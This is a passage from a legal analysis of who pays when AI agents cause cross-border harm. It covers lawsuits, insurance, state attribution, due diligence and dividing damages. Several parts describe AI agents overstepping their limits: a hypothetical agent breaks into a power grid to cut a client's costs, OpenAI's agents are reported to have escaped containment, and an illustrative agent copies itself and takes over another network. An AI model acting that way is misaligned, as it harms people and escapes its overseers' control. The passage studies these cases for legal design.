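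The United States relies more on lawsuits under the laws of individual states. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California's state courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on behalf of teenagers and adults whom chatbots had allegedly harmed. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative.

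Public authorities have also investigated ChatGPT's role before two fatal attacks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had only given factual information available from public sources.

These cases will test whether a chatbot's words can make its developer liable for what a person did next. A claim over the blackout would be simpler in that respect, because the agent caused the blackout directly.

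### When victims abroad can use national courts

Foreign victims have begun to sue AI companies. The Guardian (2026) reported in September on 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of victims of a mass shooting that killed eight people in rural Canada. The suits allege that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry out the shooting.

The most promising court is usually in the defendant's own country. American courts have jurisdiction over companies incorporated or based in their state, but they can dismiss a case if a foreign court would be more suitable, as happened with the Bhopal victims' claims. EU courts generally cannot dismiss a case on that ground if the defendant is a company based in their own country. They usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a German court might decide the hospitals' claim under State D's law.

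The hospitals could instead sue at home in State D. Its courts would probably accept jurisdiction because the damage happened there, but if the developer had no assets in State D, the hospitals would need State A's courts to enforce the judgment, and those courts could refuse. For example, in 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered the oil company Chevron to pay billions of dollars for pollution in the Amazon. In 2014 an American judge found that the claimants' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States.

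A 2019 Hague convention makes it easier to enforce foreign judgments among its members, which include the EU and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. Even between members, it might not help the hospitals, because one of its main rules for injury and property damage requires the harmful act itself to have happened in the country that gave the judgment. The developer would argue that it acted in State A and that only the harm occurred in State D.

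Claims against a foreign state face even greater obstacles, because foreign states are normally immune in national courts. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia over spyware that had infected a computer in Maryland. American law lifts immunity for some injuries, but the judges held that the whole wrong had to occur in the United States, and the attack had begun abroad. Under that reasoning, claims by State D's victims would fail in an American court, and claims by American victims of a foreign government's AI agent might fail too.

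National courts are a realistic choice if the developer is private, has assets that courts can seize, and is based in a country whose courts will hear claims from foreigners. An AI treaty could help by requiring each member to enforce other members' judgments in AI cases, as the nuclear liability conventions do for reactor accidents.

### Whether compensation can deter a catastrophe

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but it cannot pay more than it has. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay what a court orders, and a large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof.

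In a hypothetical case, a developer with $100 billion in assets can spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, which is 0.5% of $2 trillion. It is worth only $500 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its own $100 billion, so the developer would not buy it if it cared only about its expected payments.

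Compulsory insurance narrows the gap. If the developer had to insure for $200 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would reduce the premium by $1 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs. Trout argues in the 2024 insurance paper that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably not lead to more care, only to less AI development. That depends on the cost of the precaution. A developer insured for $200 billion would buy an $800 million precaution, but would buy a $2 billion one only if the required coverage were higher.

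Insurers might also make companies safer by inspecting them. American nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to power stations. The industry's own safety body once shared its warnings with a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of two top executives. Because AI insurers would have to pool their money to cover a catastrophe, Trout expected in 2024 that they would not undercut one another and would have good reason to fund safety research.

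Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more cautious. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial checks, and Trout now thinks governments would have to design the market deliberately. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers, that covers only catastrophic risks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

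For losses that no insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee, based on the estimated risk, before each large training run. In the example above, the fee would fall by $10 billion if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. Because developers pay in advance, the method could work even for human extinction, which would leave no courts or claimants.

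The fee is difficult to set. Trout would survey experts and, to encourage honesty, reward those whose answers turn out to be more common than the others had predicted. But honest experts can still disagree. If their estimates of the probability of a $2 trillion catastrophe ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the right fee would be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Trout criticises American nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. A fee based mainly on FLOP would have the same weakness.

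The legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that point to a much larger risk. If State D's blackout showed that the developer could not control its agents, the court would make the developer pay for both the blackout and the catastrophe that might have followed. Trout objects that judges would be guessing at the connection between the accident and the larger risk, and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and nobody can count on that with superintelligence.

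Compensation is a reasonable deterrent for accidents that companies and their insurers can pay for, but a weak one for anything much larger. Advance fees could help deter larger harms, but only from training that the agency knows about. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model would pay no fee, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter it if it expected to gain more from superintelligence than any court could take away.

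## When a state answers for what a company does

A state does not normally answer for what a private company does, even if it licenses and taxes the company. To hold State A responsible for the blackout, State D must show either that the company's conduct legally counts as State A's own, which lawyers call attribution, or that State A failed in its duty to prevent the harm.

*State responsibility* (International Law Commission, 2001) sets out the rules for attributing conduct to a state, in articles that courts widely accept as customary law. A court uses these rules only to decide whether an act counts as the state's, and must then decide whether the act broke an obligation.

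### Organs, public powers and adopted conduct

Article 4 makes a state answerable for its organs, which include ministries, armies, courts and town councils. If State A's army had run the agent, the attack on the hospitals would be State A's act. A federal government cannot cite its constitution to avoid responsibility for its regional governments. In 1999, the ICJ ordered the United States to do all it could to delay Arizona's execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. It also said that Arizona's governor had to respect the country's international obligations. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and the court later ruled against the United States.

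Attribution is less obvious when a state nationalises a laboratory. If State A turned the developer into a department of its defence ministry, the laboratory would be an organ of the state. If State A only bought the shares, the developer would remain a separate company, and the Commission does not consider ownership enough for attribution. It cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. State D would therefore want evidence that State A used its shares to direct a forbidden training run, such as minutes of a board meeting at which State A's officials voted for it.

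Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under national law. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. Suppose State A's law empowers a private auditor to certify training runs. If the auditor certifies an illegal run, the certificate is State A's act, but any bad tax advice the auditor gives a developer is not.

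Under Article 7, organs and bodies with public powers still act for the state when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. During the Mexican Revolution, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status. State A would likewise be responsible for an auditor who took a bribe to certify the run.

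A state can also adopt private conduct afterwards, under Article 11. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, apparently on their own initiative. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and announced that the hostages would stay, and the ICJ held in 1980 that these decisions had made the occupation an act of Iran. If the developer's agent stole model weights from State D without State A's knowledge, and State A's government then announced that it would keep and use them, State A would probably have adopted the theft. A minister's praise for the developer's ingenuity would probably not be enough on its own.

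### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the rule.

Suppose the developer has a contract with State A's defence ministry. If the ministry ordered the developer to shut down State D's power supply, the attack would be State A's act, whatever the contract called the work. If the ministry ordered only a test of State A's own grid, and the developer's staff attacked State D instead, State A would not normally answer for the attack. The Commission reasons that a state that gives lawful instructions to an outsider does not take on the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. But if State A controlled the operation itself, it would answer for the attack even if the staff had ignored an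 instruction.

The ICJ set a strict test for control in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contra rebels, but not for the contras' own crimes in general, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

Bosnia met the same obstacle in 2007 in its case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had supplied those forces with money and weapons and paid some of their officers. The judges held that the Bosnian Serb army did not depend on Serbia completely enough to count as a Serbian organ. They also found no proof that Serbia had instructed the killers or had effective control of the operation in which the massacre took place. They therefore held Serbia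 responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, but not for committing it.

In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, where it had to decide whether the Bosnian war was an international conflict. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Providing money and equipment was not enough, but helping to plan and supervise the forces' military operations was, even if Yugoslavia did not control each operation. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying an individual and choosing which rules of war applied, not deciding whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it would stretch the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far.

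Suppose the ministry pays the developer $2 billion for a cyber agent, posts officers to the project and approves its plans every three months. The developer's staff then use the agent to attack State D. State D would have a reasonable case under the overall control test. Under the effective control test, it would have to prove that the ministry directed or controlled that particular attack, and the proof would probably be in classified files.

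An AI court would probably apply the ICJ's strict effective control test unless its treaty set a different one. That test protects governments from answering for every supplier, but it also gives ministries a reason to avoid learning what their contractors are doing. A treaty could adopt the looser overall control test only for military AI contracts, where the ministry usually has officers close enough to the work to stop it.

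### AI agents that act without instructions

Perhaps nobody told the agent to attack anything, and it broke into State D's grid because the deployer had asked it to cut electricity costs.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines a similar problem for AI agents that governments deploy. It proposes that states build agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty, and considers who would be responsible if an agent breached the treaty anyway. An agent is not a legal person, and its conduct is not automatically attributed to the government that deploys it, so nobody might be responsible for the breach.

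An apparent obstacle is the Commission's comment that a state cannot act without people, so every act of a state needs "some action or omission" by someone. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that "some" is a low threshold, which people meet by choosing, configuring and prompting the agent. That seems right. Officials who put an agent into service have acted for the state, just as soldiers do when they fire a missile, and no court would need to treat the missile as an official. Attribution also does not depend on intention, so a government surprised by what its agent did is still responsible, unless the rule it broke requires intent, as the ban on genocide does.

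The article offers several ways to apply the 2001 rules to AI agents. A state could name an agent as an organ in its own law. A court could treat the agent as an organ in practice, because it depends completely on the state for computing power and prompts. Or the court could find effective control under Article 8, because a government can usually switch its agent off. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, treats the ability to order an operation to stop as part of such control.

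The off-switch argument is the weakest of these. An agent can finish an attack before anyone notices it, and the ICJ required proof that the state controlled the operation itself. If the power to stop something were enough, a government would control every company it could close. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges some tension in calling an agent both lawless and controlled. It answers that states control people by threatening consequences but can interrupt software directly. That holds only as long as the switch works, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of the environments meant to contain them.

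These arguments also do not apply to the firm in State C, which runs the agent for its own profit. The agent's unpredictability does not make the firm's act an act of the state. The article mostly leaves private deployers aside, but it suggests a treaty clause under which states would answer for any AI system deployed under their "jurisdiction or control". The word "jurisdiction" adds a lot, because it would make State C responsible for the AI systems of every company on its territory.

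It also rejects giving agents international legal personality, because that would legally separate the agent from the state using it. It remains unsettled whether a government could adopt an agent's future conduct under Article 11 before knowing what the agent will do.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation.

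Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were to blame, so the newsletter's headline reduces several causes to one. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a site that had changed and a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

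The role of Maven, the targeting software made by the American company Palantir, is less clear. Maven combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, says it contributed to almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Neither figure shows what Maven did with the record for this school.

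Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if both statements are true, the software may have contributed. A system that works as programmed will still pass on an outdated record, and the speed of the campaign left people less time to question it.

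The least is known about the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Maven reportedly ran at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that in June the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a repost from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports him as saying that such use did not breach the company's limits. That statement would not be an admission that Claude chose the school.

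In November, Iran's UN envoy alleged that the American military had used Palantir's and Anthropic's systems to select some 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). The allegation comes from a party to the war and concerns the wider campaign.

This uncertainty doesn't affect attribution. The American armed forces are a state organ, so the strike was an act of the United States whether an analyst, Maven or Claude put the school on the list. The harder legal question is whether the military took all feasible precautions to avoid hitting civilians.

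A commission that heard claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia decided a comparable case. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft aiming for the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs near a school and killed dozens of civilians. The commission accepted that crews might have loaded the same inaccurate targeting data into two aircraft's computers. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It did not have to decide which technician had made the mistake, or whether the computer's manufacturer could have prevented it.

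To determine a supplier's share of the responsibility, investigators would need to know which record Maven displayed, whether Claude summarised or ranked it, what warnings appeared and who checked them. The American government and its contractors hold the logs that would show this. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such a strike. An audit would be the most likely way to find out what the software contributed.

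The law can also protect suppliers from liability. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility. Relatives had also sued the makers of the ship's combat system, but a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

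Iran has no obvious court for a claim over the Minab strike, since the friendship treaty it used in earlier cases has ended. An AI treaty that only limited training would not provide one either, because it would not cover the strike.

### A state's own failure to prevent harm

If the developer in State A is an ordinary private company, State D will probably have to rely on State A's own failure. The ICJ's 1949 judgment about British minesweeping off Albania is also the classic authority for this kind of claim. Three weeks before the sweep, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court never decided who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

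Lawyers disagree about how far such duties extend to digital harm. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm through "physical consequences". But *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have addressed the question apply due diligence online as well as offline. A blackout that kills patients should qualify on either view, but the theft of a health database might not qualify on the narrower one.

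### What a sponsoring state must do

The fullest account of due diligence over a private company comes from the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, the company that sued the Seabed Authority in 2026. Nauru worried that a mining accident could cost more than it could pay, so it proposed asking the Chamber for an opinion. In May 2010 the Authority's council submitted three questions, the first about sponsors' legal obligations (ITLOS, *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities*). The Chamber's answer was its first decision of any kind (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17*, 2011).

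Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) interprets this as a duty of conduct, which requires the state to make the best possible efforts. Those efforts must include laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the company comply, and may include active supervision. The state must keep these laws and measures in force for as long as the company's contract runs, and review them so that they meet current standards.

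A contract between the state and the company is not enough, because outsiders could not enforce it and might never see it. For the same reasons, State A could not rely on a voluntary safety agreement with its developer, however detailed.

The standard rises with the risk and with scientific knowledge. The judges thought that mining generally called for more care than exploration, and that measures adequate today may become inadequate. Precaution is part of the duty, so a sponsor breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" just because the evidence is incomplete.

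Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Such opinions are some indication of risk, but a regulator can learn little from them about a particular model. The escape of OpenAI's agents is better evidence. After it, a government that licensed similar agents without asking how their developer contained them would have trouble showing diligence.

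Sponsors also have direct duties, including assisting the Authority, applying precaution and providing a way for victims to claim compensation. A sponsor that breaches one of these duties is not excused by having taken reasonable measures against the company's misconduct. For example, if State A's courts refused to hear compensation claims from foreign hospitals, having excellent inspectors would not be a defence.

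ITLOS refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because companies might then move to sponsoring states "of convenience". The duty of precaution can still vary with a state's scientific and technical capability. A poor country that licensed a frontier developer would therefore need competent regulators, either its own or borrowed from the treaty agency.

### When the sponsor pays nothing

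Under the convention, a sponsor is liable for damage its company causes only if the sponsor failed to take all necessary and appropriate measures and that failure caused the damage. A court cannot presume this causal link. A liable sponsor must compensate for the actual damage, minus anything the company has already paid.

This leaves two gaps. The state may have been careful while the company has too little money to pay for the damage, or the state may have been careless in a way that did not cause the damage. Some governments argued that the sponsoring state should then cover the shortfall. The judges rejected this and found nothing in customary law to fill either gap. They suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

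The second gap can be large. In 2007 the ICJ awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it by doing its duty.

### States A and B under the seabed rule

If State A licensed the developer, it would be in much the same position as a sponsor. If it had a clear law, trained inspectors and real penalties, but the developer fooled the inspectors with false logs, State A would probably have met its duty. If it had the same law but only two inspectors for 40 data centres, it would probably have failed, because due diligence includes enforcement.

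State D would still have to connect that failure to the blackout. State A would argue that more inspectors would have counted the training operations but not discovered how the agent behaved around power stations. If the deployer had removed the model's safeguards, State A would also blame State C. In the $40 billion example, State A could be in breach of the treaty and still owe nothing towards the unpaid $32 billion.

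State B is not a sponsor in the seabed sense. The convention ties sponsorship to the company's nationality or control, and the deep seabed is no state's territory. State D would need a treaty that imposes a duty on host states. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the general rule behind the Albanian case and prove what State B knew.

A court should expect different things of the two governments. State A can question the developer's managers, read its safety plans and prosecute it. State B can count the chips, measure the electricity and cut the power. If the treaty agency had warned State B about the training run and State B had done nothing, State D might have a stronger claim against it than against State A.

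### Automatic responsibility or due diligence

States can agree to a stricter rule. The Commission's articles do not apply where a state has given a special undertaking or guarantee, as the parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 have. Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. In December 2021 China cited this rule when it complained to the UN that satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX had twice come close to its space station, so it did not have to argue that the United States had supervised SpaceX badly. The American government replied that there had been no significant risk of a collision.

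An AI treaty could make State A responsible for its developer in the same way. State A would then answer for the developer's breaches of the treaty whether or not anyone suffered harm, whereas the space liability convention's duty to pay for damage on the ground arises only when there is harm.

To use invented numbers, suppose State A can spend $100 million a year on inspectors who would cut the yearly chance of the blackout from 1% to 0.5%. If State A had to pay the missing $32 billion automatically, hiring the inspectors would reduce its expected payment from $320 million a year to $160 million. The $160 million saving exceeds the inspectors' $100 million cost, so State A would hire them.

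Under a due diligence rule, State A owes nothing if it hires the inspectors. If it does not, its expected loss is $320 million multiplied by the chance that State D can prove both the failure and its effect. Hiring them is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 31%. If proof were certain, due diligence would give State A the stronger incentive, because hiring the inspectors would save it the whole $320 million.

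State A and its developer would hold most of the evidence, so proof would be far from certain. This is one reason to favour automatic responsibility. Another is that victims would otherwise bear the loss whenever a careful government licensed a company that could not pay.

The main objection is that governments might refuse to join the treaty. Nauru worried that a small country could face a bill larger than its annual budget for a fraud it had no realistic way of detecting. Developers might also move to countries outside the treaty. And a government that must pay no matter how careful it has been could have a reason to help its developer hide an accident.

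The treaty could use automatic responsibility for training runs above the limit, because they are few, need large data centres and should already have a licence. State A would have to stop the run, report it and answer for the breach even if the developer had deceived it. For compensation and for later misuse by deployers, due diligence seems fairer, provided that State A has to prove what measures it took. ITLOS declined to presume that a sponsor's failure caused the damage, so the treaty would also have to state that the court may presume causation when State A cannot produce its inspection records.

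## Dividing responsibility among several states and companies

States A, B and C may each have failed in a duty of their own, but State D would still have to prove which failures caused the blackout and how much each government owes. The companies would also blame one another. Suppose the firm in State C had rented the agent to a factory owner, who told it to cut the factory's electricity bill.

| Contributor | Possible failure | Likely defence |
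|---|---|---|
| Developer (State A) | Trained a model that breaks into power systems | The deployer gave the agent too much access |
| Host state (State B) | Ignored a warning about the training run | The developer would have trained the model elsewhere |
| Deployer (State C) | Put no limits on what the agent could reach | The developer had described the model as safe |
| User | Gave a careless instruction | Nobody would expect it to cause a blackout |
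| Someone who altered the model (variant) | Removed its safeguards | The developer had made them easy to remove |

In the variant, the developer publishes the model's weights, and a stranger in State E downloads them, alters them and runs the agent.

### Which AI system acted

Investigators have to establish which system attacked the grid and who was running it before anyone can argue about causes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this could be with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, a mapping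 service says it only relayed data, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to the person or company behind the agent, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. State D mostly needs thin identification. Once it knows that the firm in State C ran the agent, it can sue, and it matters little whether the agent's seventeen copies count as separate agents.

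Even thin identification can fail if people don't want investigators to find them. Arbel and colleagues point out that users and developers who mean no harm still have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because they might be liable later. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity. An AI treaty could require data centres to record which customer ran each agent.

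Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme, an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. They accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest enforcing the scheme by controlling access to computing and to American markets. This would help State D if the deployer was an ordinary business, but it would help much less against the stranger in State E, who could run the altered model on a private computer without a certificate.

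The evidence may only narrow the search to two suspects. Suppose firms in two countries ran identical copies of the agent, only one copy attacked the grid, and the logs are gone. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins was the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support. An international court probably would not do the same without a treaty rule allowing it, because it would be making an innocent party pay.

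### Factual causes, legal causes and intervening acts

Under the "but for" test, an act or omission is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Both the factory owner's instruction and the construction of the power station pass this test, so courts also ask whether the link is close enough to justify liability. The answer usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what the broken rule was meant to prevent. Few judges would call a blackout a foreseeable result of asking for a cheaper electricity bill, so the factory owner would probably not be liable.

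A deliberate act by somebody else often breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, but not if the defendant had a duty to guard against that act. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. The ship left Britain unarmed, took on guns in the Azores and captured or destroyed about 65 merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships. The captain chose to attack, but Britain, as a neutral state, had a duty to stop such ships from leaving in order to prevent attacks of that kind. The arbitrators rejected a further American claim for losses from the prolonging of the war because those losses were too indirect.

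The same reasoning would apply to the altered model. If the treaty banned the release of powerful weights because strangers might remove the safeguards, the developer could hardly use the stranger's act as a defence. If the treaty allowed release, the developer would have a much stronger defence, unless it knew that this particular model could attack power systems.

National law does not settle how to divide responsibility either. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company is the more obvious defendant, but the developer's responsibility is unclear.

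State B's defence is harder to assess. If three other countries would have hosted the training run, the blackout would probably have happened even if State B had refused. But a court that accepted this defence would have to excuse every host, since each could name another. A better test would be what would have happened if every possible host had obeyed the treaty.

### The 2025 climate opinion

Climate change raises similar problems with far more contributors. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on states' obligations to protect the climate. Some governments had argued to the court that it would be unfair to hold any one state responsible because so many countries and companies emit greenhouse gases.

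The judges disagreed. A state's duty of due diligence includes regulating private emitters. An injured state can make a claim against one polluting state without making claims against the others. It must prove causation to obtain reparation for damage, but not to establish a breach.

The judges kept their existing test for causation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and said that it was flexible enough for climate cases. They rejected both the view of some participants that causation was impossible to prove in this field and the view of others that the court should presume it. A claimant has to link a particular event, such as a flood, to climate change, and then link the damage to a particular state or group of states. Scientific evidence can often establish the first link, but a court has to assess the second link case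 by case.

Much of this applies to the blackout. State D could sue State A for poor supervision without also suing States B and C, and State A could not escape responsibility just because the deployer had also been careless.

The comparison with climate change fails when a court has to divide compensation. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever a factory emits it, and governments report their emissions, so the judges could say that science can determine each state's total contribution. Contributions to harm from AI have no common unit, so a court cannot add up the developer's 8.4 × 10²³ operations, State B's failure to heed a warning and the deployer's weak access controls.

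AI cases should be easier than climate cases in another respect. Investigators with complete logs might trace an agent's commands from the data centre to the power station, whereas a climate claimant has to rely on statistics about how emissions change the odds of a flood. A blackout might also have only three or four serious contributors, while every country emits greenhouse gases.

The opinion gives no formula for dividing damages. It relies on the court's 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in a war that also involved other states and armed groups. In that judgment, the court recognised that, depending on the facts of the case, one actor must repair all the damage or judges should allocate part of it to each actor.

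### Dividing a loss of $120 million

Suppose the developer, State B and the deployer all failed, and the blackout cost $120 million. The blackout required the developer's failure and a failure by either State B or the deployer. Perhaps either of the latter two could have shut the agent down in time.

Under the "but for" test, only the developer counts as a cause of the blackout, because the blackout would not have happened without the developer's failure. State B and the deployer also failed, but either one's failure, combined with the developer's, would have been enough. Each can therefore use the other's carelessness as an excuse, although the blackout could not have happened if both had been careful.

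A method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 avoids this result. It adds the three failures one at a time, assigns the whole loss to the one that makes the blackout possible, and averages the results over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Failure that completes the cause |
|---|---|
| Developer, State B, deployer | State B |
| Developer, deployer, State B | Deployer |
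| State B, developer, deployer | Developer |
| State B, deployer, developer | Developer |
| Deployer, developer, State B | Developer |
| Deployer, State B, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the cause in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6 × $120 million = $80 million. State B and the deployer each complete it in one order, so their shares are 1/6 × $120 million = $20 million each.

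This is an illustration, not existing law. Courts could instead divide the loss equally or make each party liable for all of it. The results differ most when a party can't pay. In the last column below, the developer has only $50 million, and the others can pay whatever they owe.

| Rule (amounts in $ million) | Developer owes | State B owes | Deployer owes | State D receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
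| "But for" test alone | 120 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 80 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Full liability of each | Up to 120 | Up to 120 | Up to 120 | 120 |

Equal shares are simple, but they charge the developer, whose failure was essential, the same amount as each of the two contributors who could have replaced each other. Full liability protects State D best, because State D can collect the whole $120 million from whichever responsible party has money, and the payers then argue among themselves. But State B, whose share is $20 million, could end up paying $70 million or more if the developer is bankrupt.

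The Shapley value reflects how much each failure mattered, but not how blameworthy it was. The developer would owe $80 million whether it had made an honest mistake or knowingly released a dangerous model. The result also depends on which parties the court counts, so State D's lawyers could change everyone's share by adding another defendant. For example, if State A's poor supervision was a fourth failure, as essential as the developer's, the developer and State A would each owe $50 million, and State B and the deployer would each owe $10 million.

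Judges would also have to know what would have happened under every combination of failures, and they will rarely have enough evidence to tell. The calculation is probably more useful for checking whether a proposed division is reasonable than for deciding a case.

As a compromise, some American states hold a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50%. If a treaty applied a 50% threshold to the original Shapley shares, the developer could owe up to $120 million, and State B would never owe more than $20 million. State D would then bear some of the risk that the developer could not pay. If all claims were channelled to one operator, the victims would not have to argue over shares of responsibility, though the operator might still have to do so with the other states and companies.

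### Several states under Article 47

Under Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible for it. The injured state may not recover more than its loss, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim a contribution from the others.

Article 47 applies only if the states committed the same act. If States A and B had run the data centre through a joint agency, the agency's unlawful training run would be the act of both. In the original incident, though, State A supervised its developer badly, State B ignored a warning, and State C let the deployer run a dangerous agent. These are three separate wrongs that contributed to the same damage.

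The Commission's commentary says that when states commit separate wrongs, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. Its example is the mining of two British destroyers off Albania in 1946. Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain's entire claim of £843,947.

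State D would cite that case to demand the full $120 million from State A. State A would reply that the Commission recognised no general rule of "joint and several" responsibility, the usual term in national law for making each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss. It would also cite the 2022 judgment, which allows judges to allocate part of the damage to each actor. Both arguments are reasonable, so a treaty should settle the point.

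The 1972 space liability convention provides a model. If satellites from two countries collide and the debris injures people in a third, the third country can claim full compensation from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault or, if nobody can establish how much each was at fault, equally. Victims do not have to wait for the two countries to settle their shares. This arrangement would work less well for the blackout if one of the responsible states had never accepted the court's power to order it to contribute.

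### How an absent state can block a claim

Albania did not pay the £843,947, so Britain tried to collect it from about 2.3 tonnes of gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. The gold had belonged to Albania's national bank. Italy also claimed it, as compensation for Albania's seizure of the bank, in which Italy had held most of the shares. Italy asked the International Court of Justice to decide, but Albania did not take part in the case.

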